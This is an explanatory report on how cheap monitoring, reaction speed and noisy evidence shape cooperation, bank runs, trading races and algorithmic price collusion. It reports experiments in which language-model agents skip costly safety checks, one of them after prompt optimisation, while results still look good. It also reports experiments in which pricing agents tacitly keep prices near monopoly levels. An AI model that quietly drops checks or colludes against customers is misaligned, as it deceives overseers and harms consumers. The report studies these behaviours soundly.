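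Deterrence is harder if offenders can adapt. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a regulator and a firm that can redesign a harmful practice each time the regulator catches it. The regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch. The firm may keep redesigning, stop after the regulator first catches it, or obey the law from the start, depending on how good detection is.

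A little more monitoring may achieve nothing. In a simplified example, a misleading advertisement earns a firm $10,000 a week until the regulator recognises it and imposes a $5,000 fine. A new version costs $25,000 to design and eventually brings another fine, so it is profitable only if it runs for more than three weeks. Extra monitoring therefore won't deter the firm if detection still takes longer than that.

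| Weeks until the regulator recognises a version | What the firm does | Cases a year from this firm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Keeps redesigning | About 5 |
| 5 | Keeps redesigning | About 10 |
| 2 | Stops after the first fine | 1 in total |

If the regulator buys AI that cuts the time it takes to recognise a misleading advertisement from ten weeks to five, it has twice as many cases, but customers still see a misleading advertisement every week. The harm stops only when recognition takes less than three weeks. If the firm also buys AI and cuts the cost of a redesign to $5,000, the regulator has to recognise each version within a week to stop the harm.

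Jin and colleagues add that false alarms matter as much as missed violations when people have to review what the AI flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 advertisements break the law, and the AI catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the lawful ones. Staff then receive 585 flags, of which 495 are false. If they have time to review 200, they will confirm about 31 violations. An AI that caught all 100 violations with the same rate of false alarms would raise this only to about 34. If the first AI instead flagged only 1% of the lawful advertisements, staff would receive 189 flags and could review them all, confirming 90 violations.

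The threshold comes from a model, and its level in any real industry is unknown. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates a related problem, in which firms learn how close they can go to a legal limit that a computer can check. Ordinary updates to the rules barely reduced the harm to consumers, from 0.202 to 0.194 on the simulation's scale. Rules designed to prevent gaming reduced it by 0.025. These results depend on assumptions about how firms behave, but they too suggest that a regulator needs more than extra detection.

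### Do AI agents check when they can?

All this assumes that agents will check once checking is cheap. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In it, language models chose between a reward for their own work and paying to uncover a danger to another agent. In one test, Malenfant scripted the other agent's behaviour and varied how much of the team's reward went to the model that made the check.

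OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always checked when doing so would leave it slightly better off, and never when it would leave it slightly worse off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking helped the team but left the model worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. All three understood the payoffs, so they differed in what they were willing to give up. But Fable 5 was much less generous when its partner was another live model. When there was no fee, checking still meant giving up the reward for its own work, and it checked only 56% of the time. At the highest fee it never checked.

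Agents can also learn to skip checks. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, so that its team would score better. The team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which it checked fell from 51% to 0.3%. The most attractive option had always been the dangerous one, so the model could avoid it without checking. Success dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when he reversed it. A company that judged its agents only by results might not notice that they had stopped checking.

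Evidence from AI agents is missing for the other arrangements. The arguments about insurance and debt come from models of people who calculate perfectly. There seem to be no experiments on whether language models refuse to share a risk once they have seen a forecast, or start examining a claim when checking becomes easier. It is also unknown whether agents give less when someone controls them, as Falk and Kosfeld's subjects did. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a way to decide how strictly to verify a personal AI agent's work, but leaves out how the agent might adapt to the verification.

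### Where ignorance is necessary

One way to test whether an arrangement needs ignorance is to imagine that checking takes no effort and everyone can renegotiate. Speeding fines don't need ignorance, since a smaller fine would then deter speeding as well as before. The farmers do need it, but only until they sign, because they couldn't agree on terms if they already knew where the storm would strike. After that, an easy way to check the harvest would help them, because neither could hide grain from the other.

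Debt depends on ignorance only while it carries a risk worth examining, and a guarantee can remove most of that risk for a fee. A person with an old conviction is less able to renegotiate, because landlords and employers can search the records without asking. A law can forbid them to use what they find, as some places do for employers, but it cannot make a neighbour forget the conviction. Protecting this kind of privacy requires keeping the search difficult or making it illegal.

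Trust at work depends more on a manager's restraint than on the manager's ignorance. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, imposing a minimum on the agent cost the principal nothing, yet principals earned more by leaving the agent free when the minimum was low. Cheap AI monitoring could make restraint more meaningful, since a manager who passes up a free check shows more trust than one who passes up an expensive one. But staff must be able to tell that the manager has passed it up, and they can't see whether an AI agent is reading their messages.

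## Slow communication: when faster messages help and when they harm

Business partners who deal by post may need a week to discover a broken promise and respond to it. AI agents that exchange messages directly may need only seconds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this should make cooperation easier. Let Δ be the time between one decision and the next, and r the rate at which the future loses value, either because people are impatient or because the relationship may end. Then δ = e^(−rΔ). Cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/2, so

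e^(−rΔ) ≥ 1/2, which means Δ ≤ 0.69/r.

If the future lost value only through interest at 5% a year, partners could take almost 14 years to respond to cheating. Speed therefore matters mainly in relationships that may end soon. Suppose two firms share a project that a client could cancel any day and that lasts ten days on average, so r is 0.1 a day. The firms must then be able to respond within 6.9 days, so weekly letters are slightly too slow. If they can respond within an hour, a firm that cheats gains one point a day for that hour, or about 0.04 points, and then loses one point a day for the rest of the project, or about 10 points.

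### One minute of the prisoner's dilemma

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested how speed affected students playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each student played for 60 seconds with one partner and then moved on to another. Over a full minute, two players who cooperated earned 10 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 14 or 18, depending on the version, and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, they earned 4 or 8 each.

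In a one-minute game, some students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw their partner's switches at once. The median pair spent 89% of the time in mutual cooperation. When the minute was divided into eight rounds, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each round, the median fell to 25%. With a single decision for the whole minute, it was zero. The stakes were the same in all three cases.

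Further sessions used one version of the payoffs and varied the number of rounds from 2 to 60. Cooperation never developed with 2 or 4 rounds, but with 60 it came close to the level in continuous play.

These results don't test the formula directly, because both players knew when the minute would end. By the usual unravelling argument, they should have defected from the start. Friedman and Oprea explain the cooperation by assuming that players accept slightly less than the best possible payoff. A player who plans to cooperate until the partner defects loses at most

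(x + y − 10)τ

compared with the best possible timing. Here x is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, y is the payoff when both defect, and τ is the reaction time as a share of the minute. With x = 18 and y = 4, a player who reacts within 1% of the minute risks only 0.12 points. A player who has to wait for the next of eight rounds risks 1.5 points, and so has more reason to defect early.

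The students typically responded to a defection within 0.62 seconds. In almost half of the cases, nobody broke off cooperation, and when it broke down only once, it usually did so in the last three seconds. A fixed end may even help when players can react this fast. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time horizon and cooperation in continuous time*, found that cooperation in continuous-time games was easier to sustain with a fixed end than with a random one, the opposite of the pattern in games with separate rounds.

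AI agents are not always faster than these students, because a language model that reasons in writing before each choice often takes longer than 0.62 seconds. Agents save the most time where a person would have to read a long message, draft a reply and find a moment to send it.

### Reacting to noise

The students could also see exactly what their partners did. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) describes an experiment in which players see only the market price, not each other's output. Two firms each produce 3 or 4 units per period, and they earn more if both produce 3 than if both produce 4. The price averages 6 if both produce 3 and 5 if one cheats by producing 4, but a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3 moves it up or down. Even when both firms cooperate, the shock pushes the price below 5 in 22% of periods.

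If the firms start a price war whenever the price is below 5, they have a 63% chance of starting one by mistake within four periods. If they look only at the average of four prices, the chance is 6%, because high and low shocks tend to cancel out. Firms that react every period could also reduce the chance to 6% by ignoring any price above 3.2, but they would then catch a cheat within four periods only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for firms that use the average.

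An agreement to wait for four prices before reacting works only if the firms cannot change their output in the meantime. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). Suppose the firms can change their output every period. After a high first price, the average will probably stay above the threshold, so a firm can overproduce with little risk. After a low price, one firm has to cut output to prevent a price war, and each hopes the other will do it. Both firms foresee this and overproduce from the start.

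The conflict between speed and evidence can be put into one condition. Let q be the chance that an alarm follows when one player cheats, and f the chance of an alarm when both cooperate. If an alarm ends cooperation for good, cooperation requires

q − 2f ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

Without false alarms, this is the condition from the previous section, δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). False alarms count twice because they make cooperation less valuable and also mean that an honest player is sometimes punished. The condition holds for the prisoner's dilemma used so far and for the two firms.

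The table applies it to the firms, with r = 0.1 per period. In each row, the firms use the price threshold that maximizes q − 2f.

| Periods between decisions | Chance of catching a cheat (q) | Chance of a false alarm (f) | q − 2f | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 5.37% | 2.30% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 30.28% | 9.93% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 46.29% | 11.88% | 22.5% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 55.80% | 11.77% | 32.3% | 35.0% |

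The firms can sustain cooperation only if they decide every two periods. With three periods between decisions, a firm can profit from cheating for too long, and with one period or less, the evidence is too weak. If the firms could see each other's output, q would be 100% and f would be zero, so cooperation would be possible in every row.

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) first showed, in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, that frequent decisions can harm cooperation in this way. A lower interest rate, more frequent decisions and faster reports all have the same effect when players observe each other perfectly, but not when the information is noisy.

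Sannikov and Skrzypacz went further and proved that two firms lose all the gains from collusion as the time between decisions approaches zero, even if they can make side payments to each other. When that time is already very short, dividing it by 100 also divides the gain from cheating once by 100. But the false alarms that come with deterring cheating become only about ten times rarer per decision, and there are 100 times as many decisions. The false alarms then set off price wars so often that collusion earns the firms nothing extra.

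The proof assumes that noisy information arrives in a steady stream and reveals only the firms' total output. Some cooperation can survive rapid decisions if the evidence instead comes as separate pieces of bad news, such as customer complaints, that cheating makes more likely. Good news is less useful because its absence over a short time means very little. An hour without a sale is weak evidence that a partner has stopped trying to sell.

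A cartel of companies that made lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem. The companies first agreed on a target price, but when the price fell, they couldn't tell who had sold too much. They had their trade association collect monthly output figures from each company, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly reports were slower than the market price, but they showed what each company had done. Customers would have been better off if the cartel had kept reacting to the price.

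Laboratory evidence for the theory is mixed. In the final version of *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (2019), Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo let students change output every one, two or three periods. The students cooperated 28%, 24% and 23% of the time, respectively, with no significant difference. The margins in the table are so narrow that this is not very surprising. Collusion became much more common when students could chat before each game, and this effect was far larger than that of decision speed. With chat, collusion was significantly more common when students had two periods between decisions than when they had one or three.

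### Depositors who all move at once

Banks lend money for years but let depositors withdraw at any time. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that such a bank can survive or collapse depending only on what its depositors expect each other to do.

Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 unit of money in a bank. The bank's loans pay back 2 per unit if it waits, but only 1 if it ends them early. It promises 1.20 to anyone who withdraws early, which insures people against suddenly needing money. If 25 people withdraw early, the bank pays out 30, and the other 75 later share 140, or about 1.87 each. If everyone tries to withdraw early, the bank runs out of money after paying 83 people, and the last 17 get nothing.

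A depositor who doesn't need the money should leave it in the bank unless more than about 66 others will withdraw. Nobody gains by withdrawing while the others leave their money in, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. But once people expect a run, it makes sense to join it, even if the bank's loans are sound.

All the depositors in this model decide at once, so it doesn't include delay. In practice, slow withdrawals gave a bank time to borrow, sell assets or find a buyer, and gave its customers time to find out whether a rumour was true. A bank with $20 billion in cash can last 16 days if it loses $1.25 billion a day, but only half a day if it loses $40 billion a day.

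Both rates come from real bank runs. According to the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, Wachovia lost about $10 billion over 8 days in 2008, and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023 alone. Its managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed it. The actual and expected withdrawals together came to about 85% of its deposits.

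The bank's own weaknesses, rather than speed, were the root cause. It had bought long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose, and on 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to technology companies and investors who knew each other and coordinated their withdrawals, spurred on by social media. In 2022 the bank did not test whether it could borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility. The review concludes that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, but could have made its failure more orderly.

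The Fed was partly judging its own supervision in this review. In March 2026 it hired a third party to examine the bank's failure independently, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

The 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank happened without AI agents, and any effect of agents on bank runs is still hypothetical. A company's agent might check the news every minute and move uninsured deposits at the first bad sign. Most of these signs would be false alarms, which are more dangerous for a bank than for a cartel because enough withdrawals can make a sound bank fail. The danger would grow if many companies used copies of the same agent. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2025 that AI could lead financial firms to act alike under stress and so amplify a shock.

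Insured depositors have no reason to join a bank run, but their AI agents could still make banks less stable. Households often leave savings in low-interest accounts because switching is a nuisance. A household with $20,000 in an account paying 0.5% gives up $700 a year if another bank offers 4%. Banks rely on this inertia for cheap and steady funding. If agents moved the money whenever a better rate appeared, savers would earn more, and banks would find it riskier to make long loans.

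Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, gives more reassuring results. It repeated classic laboratory studies of herding among traders, with language models in place of people. The models relied more on private information than people had and were less inclined to follow the crowd, but they could be led to herd when told to maximise profit. These results may not carry over to bank deposits, because a trader in these studies gains by being right about an asset's value, whereas a depositor who is right about a bank's loans can still lose everything by waiting during a run.

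### A race for old prices

Stock exchanges usually process orders one at a time, as they arrive. In a 2015 paper, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argue that this turns trading into a wasteful race. They studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price moves in one city, offers in the other are out of date for a few milliseconds. The first trader to react can buy at the old price and sell at the new one.

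These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each hardly changed. Competition had only raised the speed traders needed to capture it. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between the two cities that saved 3 milliseconds on a round trip.

Suppose an outdated price is worth $100 to the first firm that reacts to it. If ten equally fast firms compete, each has a one in ten chance of winning and would spend up to $10 on speed to keep that chance. Together they may spend $100 to decide which of them gets $100 from another trader. All ten would save money if they stayed slow, but each would gain by being slightly faster than the rest.

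Ordinary investors also pay for the race. If the firm that posted the outdated price is one of the ten, it has a one in ten chance of cancelling its offer before someone else accepts it. To cover its losses when someone else is faster, it charges everyone a little more to trade.

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which Brunnermeier recommends as a way to counter collusion. An exchange might execute all waiting orders at a single price every tenth of a second, a delay that human investors would not notice. A firm one millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if news came when it had time to react before the auction and they did not, which would happen about 1% of the time. Otherwise, several firms would learn the news before the auction and have to compete on price.

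The lysine cartel suggests that slower reports can help a cartel if they reveal what each member did. To work against collusion, the auctions should therefore publish as little as possible about individual traders.

Today's language models are too slow to compete over 7 milliseconds, and simpler programs were doing so long before AI agents existed. Agents are more likely to start a similar race over information that takes longer to understand, such as a court ruling or a company's annual report. People now need minutes or hours to work out what such a document means for a share price. If agents cut this to seconds, prices would reflect the news sooner, which is useful to investors. Cutting it from two seconds to one would help investors far less, though firms might pay just as much to do it.

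### How fast is too fast?

More accurate information can make speed safe in a partnership or a bank run, though it would not end the trading race, where everyone already has accurate information. Suppose the random shocks to the two firms' prices were half as large, with a standard deviation of 0.65. The firms could then sustain cooperation by deciding at any interval from about a sixteenth of a period to six and a half periods. With the original shocks, they failed even when they decided once per period, so in this example twice the accuracy lets them react about sixteen times as fast.

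Whether faster agents help therefore depends on how reliable their evidence is when they act. An agent that sees in a shared ledger that a payment is missing can stop the next shipment at once. A late delivery may be due to traffic, so the agent should look at a month of deliveries before it punishes the supplier. Sellers that reprice faster than their rivals have reliable evidence if they can see each other's prices, but not if they have to guess from their own sales whether rivals are giving secret discounts.

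Waiting for better evidence can hurt an agent if the others don't wait. A depositor's agent that spends a day checking a rumour may find that the other agents have emptied the bank. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank that knows how many people really need their money can prevent this by stopping withdrawals once it has paid that many. In the example, it would stop after the 25th withdrawal and have enough left to pay the other 75 depositors in full later. They would then have no reason to run, however fast their agents were.

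## What pricing algorithms show about rivals that never tire

Sellers who all keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Each seller is tempted to charge slightly less than the others, so limits that make this cooperation difficult protect buyers.

The economist George Stigler explained in 1964 that colluding sellers need to settle on a price, notice when somebody undercuts it, and respond strongly enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Secret discounts make undercutting hard to notice. Stigler showed that rivals can look for suspicious shifts in sales, but that this becomes less reliable as the number of sellers grows.

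When sellers post their prices, rivals can use software to monitor them. The manager of a petrol station might check a rival's price twice a day, while a program can check it every minute, day and night, and match a price cut before many drivers have switched. Tacit collusion occurs when rivals keep prices high through mutual expectation, without any agreement. A price is supracompetitive if it is above the level that independent competition would produce.

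### Turner, Posner and the missing agreement

Antitrust law mainly targets agreements. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, so two sellers who agree to raise their prices can go to prison. If the sellers instead watch each other's posted prices and raise their own because each expects the other to follow, they normally break no law, even though customers may pay just as much.

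In 1962 the law professor Donald Turner argued that courts should not punish this kind of parallel pricing, because a seller with few rivals is acting sensibly when it considers how they will react. Turner also saw no practical remedy. A court can order sellers to stop meeting, but it can hardly order them to ignore their rivals' likely reactions when they set prices, unless it is willing to regulate the prices itself.

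Richard Posner, then also a law professor, disagreed in 1969. Drawing on Stigler's work, he argued that having few sellers doesn't automatically lead to high prices, because the sellers must choose to keep prices high. A seller who raises its price in the hope that others will follow is in effect making an offer, which the others accept by following. Posner thought the law could treat this as an agreement, and that penalties would deter it as they deter other collusion.

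American courts have mostly sided with Turner. In 2015 Posner, by then a federal judge, wrote a decision rejecting a claim that mobile phone companies had conspired to raise text message prices. The evidence did not prove an express agreement, and tacit collusion alone was legal.

Turner's practical objection is weaker for software, because a court can't make a manager forget a rival's price but could order a company to keep that price out of its pricing program. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms that support collusion. Such a rule requires evidence about which algorithms support collusion and why.

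### Programs that learn by trial and error

The best-known simulations, published in 2020 by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors, used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a score for every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest score, but occasionally tries another at random. It then updates the chosen price's score according to the profit it earns.

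Two such programs set prices for rival products that each cost 1 to make. Under competition, each would sell for 1.47, while a single owner of both products would charge 1.92. After long training, the programs earned about 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competition. With four programs, the share was 56%. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and both returned to the old level over several rounds. The cut usually lowered the first program's total profit, as it would if the rival were deliberately punishing it.

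Critics such as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that prices may also be high simply because the programs have not explored enough. Suppose a program first tries a low price in a round when its rival happens to charge even less. It earns little, gives the low price a bad score and may seldom try it again. If both programs make this mistake, prices stay high even though neither would punish a cut. Better software would discover that undercutting pays, so these high prices should disappear as programs improve. If the programs really do punish price cuts, however, prices may stay high even with better software.

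The forced price cut is good evidence of punishment in that experiment, but other programs behave differently. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other learning programs in every possible pairing, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were close to the competitive price.

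Slow training is another reason to doubt that companies would use such programs. The programs that Calvano and his co-authors studied needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour.

### Petrol stations and online pharmacies

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In a study published in its final form in 2024, Stephanie Assad and three co-authors could not see which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

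In the 2020 version of the study, profit margins in markets with two stations rose by 28% when both adopted the software, and did not change when only one did. Stations without a nearby competitor did not earn more, although they should have if the software merely helped stations judge demand. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs or their owners had to learn to keep prices high. If a station keeps 8 cents of a price of €1.40 per litre, a 28% higher margin means drivers pay only about 2 cents more per litre.

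Germany had required stations to report price changes for publication since 2013, so newly available data can't explain an increase that came years later. Constant watching and fast reactions more likely explain it. But the researchers did not know whose software each station used. Some pairs of stations may have bought the same program, which could have contributed to the increase.

Sellers can also raise prices without punishing anyone, if one of them can change its prices faster than the other. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large American online retailers. Two retailers could change their prices every hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

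A simple example shows why unequal speed matters. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 168 units, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges $56. Now suppose one seller must fix its price for a week, while the other can respond immediately.

| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
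| **Both choose at once** | $56 | 112 | $6,272 |
| **Slow seller** | $60 | 105 | $6,300 |
| **Fast seller** | $57 | 114 | $6,498 |

The slow seller knows that the fast one will follow a price cut, so cutting would win few customers. It charges more instead, which lets the fast seller raise its price and still be cheaper. Both earn more, and neither has to remember anything or threaten the other. Brown and MacKay estimate from their model that pricing algorithms of this kind raise average prices by about 5%.

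### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices from the first day, without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed OpenAI's GPT-4 in the two-seller market that Calvano and his co-authors had used. A separate agent set each seller's prices over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 past rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand depended on price or that their rival was a computer, and the agents could not message each other.

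The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different strategies. The first version warned the agent not to undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, with profits close to a monopoly's. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new knowledge, since agents with the first version consistently said yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more. The wording apparently changed which strategies the agents considered. A merchant could therefore cause higher prices with an instruction that looks harmless.

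Telling the agents to value early profit over later profit did little to lower prices, which averaged 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. The agents' notes mentioned price wars more often when they had the instruction.

Fish and her co-authors searched those notes for the reason for the high prices. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those seemed to be about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to an earlier round, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These changes are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they show that notes about avoiding a price war can directly raise prices.

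The agents also followed each other's price changes, but only weakly. With the first instructions, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next round, and this effect then faded slowly. If a rival reacted only this weakly, a seller that permanently cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.60 would earn about 14% more than before, by the experiment's demand formula. A large cut might have provoked a harsher response than this average. Even so, the agents seem to have expected more retaliation than they faced.

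In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first instructions with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Prices averaged 1.79, still well above the competitive 1.47. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* also reports prices above the competitive level in separate two-seller simulations run in English and Portuguese.

The effect is weaker in some models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. With the first set of instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second set, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

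### When sellers are not alike

Most of these experiments give every seller the same agent. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the sellers differ. They used a freely downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters and ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
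|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents with the same data | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient agent, one interested only in the present round | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

Differences in patience and data removed more than half of the price increase. Both results agree with the repeated-game model. The Q-learning program and the language model never settled on a stable price. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

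Keppo and colleagues also conclude that additional sellers break up collusion. They compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table below instead uses the competitive and monopoly prices that their demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Agents' price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap |
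|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.10 | 26% |

Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price. Prices fell with a fourth and fifth seller, as Stigler's theory predicts, but even the lowest price among five agents was about 15% above the competitive price.

Collusion was also less fragile when the researchers used GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92, so they would have earned more by charging less. The price fell to 2.00 when the agents differed in patience and to 2.09 when they differed in data. Both prices were still above the monopoly price, although each of these results comes from only five runs.

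*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) reports a larger test of mixed markets, using the cheapest models from four companies. Each market had four sellers and lasted 200 rounds, and each mixture of models ran 20 times. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, they earned on average 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% for Google's Gemini model and 24% for DeepSeek's. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT-5 nano earned less than they would have under competition, because their prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

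Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices, and Lee found no significant difference between mixed and uniform markets overall. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers were the most collusive, at 92%, while markets with one seller of each kind averaged 2%. Only the result for one seller of each kind was statistically significant, and only on some tests.

The sellers who kept prices high often profited least. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. The slightly lower price attracted enough customers for the DeepSeek sellers to earn 87% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers.

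A person running a shop might retaliate when a rival undercuts them, but the models seldom did once prices had settled. After a rival newly undercut it, a Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. The high prices seem to have lasted because the agents stopped trying other prices, which is closer to the critics' explanation of the Q-learning results than to punishment.

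### Tirelessness, shared training and shared data

The experiments give little reason to blame long memory for high prices. The programs tested by Calvano and colleagues remembered one round, Lee's agents saw 20, and the agents tested by Fish and colleagues saw up to 100, yet all of them could keep prices high. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, longer histories often made language models less cooperative.

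The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. Bichler and colleagues started with agents that set a price every round after reading the full record, including the rival's prices, and then changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices most, while the form in which the agent gave its price made little difference. Summaries that might help business partners avoid a feud could therefore also make it harder for sellers to overcharge customers. However, each version ran only five times, and the results varied widely.

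The language-model experiments don't test speed or tirelessness, because all the sellers set their prices at the same pace. The evidence on both comes from the German petrol stations and the American retailers, whose software was much simpler than a language model. Agents that read competitors' websites could also monitor rivals' prices for goods that are harder to compare, such as hotel rooms or repairs.

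Companies have a reason to adopt such agents even without collusion. When Bichler and colleagues paired language-model agents with four standard learning programs, the agents earned 71–72% of the profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting the programs. Customers may therefore benefit at first and pay more once all the sellers have agents. However, one program that made full use of its rival's prices took 71% of the profit against a language-model agent.

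Shared training can coordinate sellers before they have observed anything. In Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Human sellers would normally need a conversation or a long adjustment to agree so exactly. The shared price was not always sensible, however. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, prices stayed at 3.00, well above the monopoly level of 2.05.

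Cao and Hu (2026), in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, analyse two sellers who take advice from the same model, which its developer retrains from time to time. A simplified version with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier shows how this can raise prices. Let a high price count as cooperating and a low price as defecting. Suppose the model recommends each equally often, and the two sellers receive the same advice in a share m of rounds. The average payoffs are then

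high-price advice: 2m
low-price advice: m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m.

High-price advice does better whenever m is above 3/4. If the developer retrains the model on these results, the model will recommend high prices more often. Yet a seller who ignored the advice and undercut would still earn more in that round, so the high prices depend on both sellers following the advice without question.

In Cao and Hu's full model, long-run prices depend on how closely the AI model's recommendations follow its internal leaning. Prices always become competitive below a certain threshold, but above it they stay high if the AI model starts out favouring high prices. Settings that make its answers more consistent, which companies want for ordinary reasons, can be enough to cross the threshold. Retraining less often on larger batches of data makes the high prices more stable.

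Shared data are a separate problem, because a seller can learn things from them that it couldn't learn by watching its rivals. A landlord can see the rents that rivals advertise, but not the discounts they give or how many flats they expect to be empty next month. In their experiment on unequal data, Keppo and colleagues hid one seller's past prices from the other, but no seller received confidential data. They present the result as direct evidence that sharing confidential data supports collusion, but it shows only that sellers need to see each other's prices to collude, not how much confidential data would add.

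### The law in late 2026

In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage can no longer use rivals' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old, which restores some of the delay that once made it hard for landlords to follow each other's rents. RealPage also agreed to change features that discouraged rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It did not admit wrongdoing.

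California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026. It applies in all industries to pricing software that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. The law prohibits using such software as part of a conspiracy or pressuring another business to adopt the recommended price. It also makes antitrust lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to rule out that the businesses acted independently.

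New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes but is stricter. A landlord breaks it by knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data and recommends prices. Prosecutors do not have to show that the landlords communicated with each other.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority explained in *AI and collusion* (March 2026) that sellers clearly break the law if they use software to carry out a price-fixing agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. Exchanging confidential information through a shared software supplier can also be illegal. Companies risk fines of up to 10% of their annual turnover, and people who report a cartel can receive up to £250,000.

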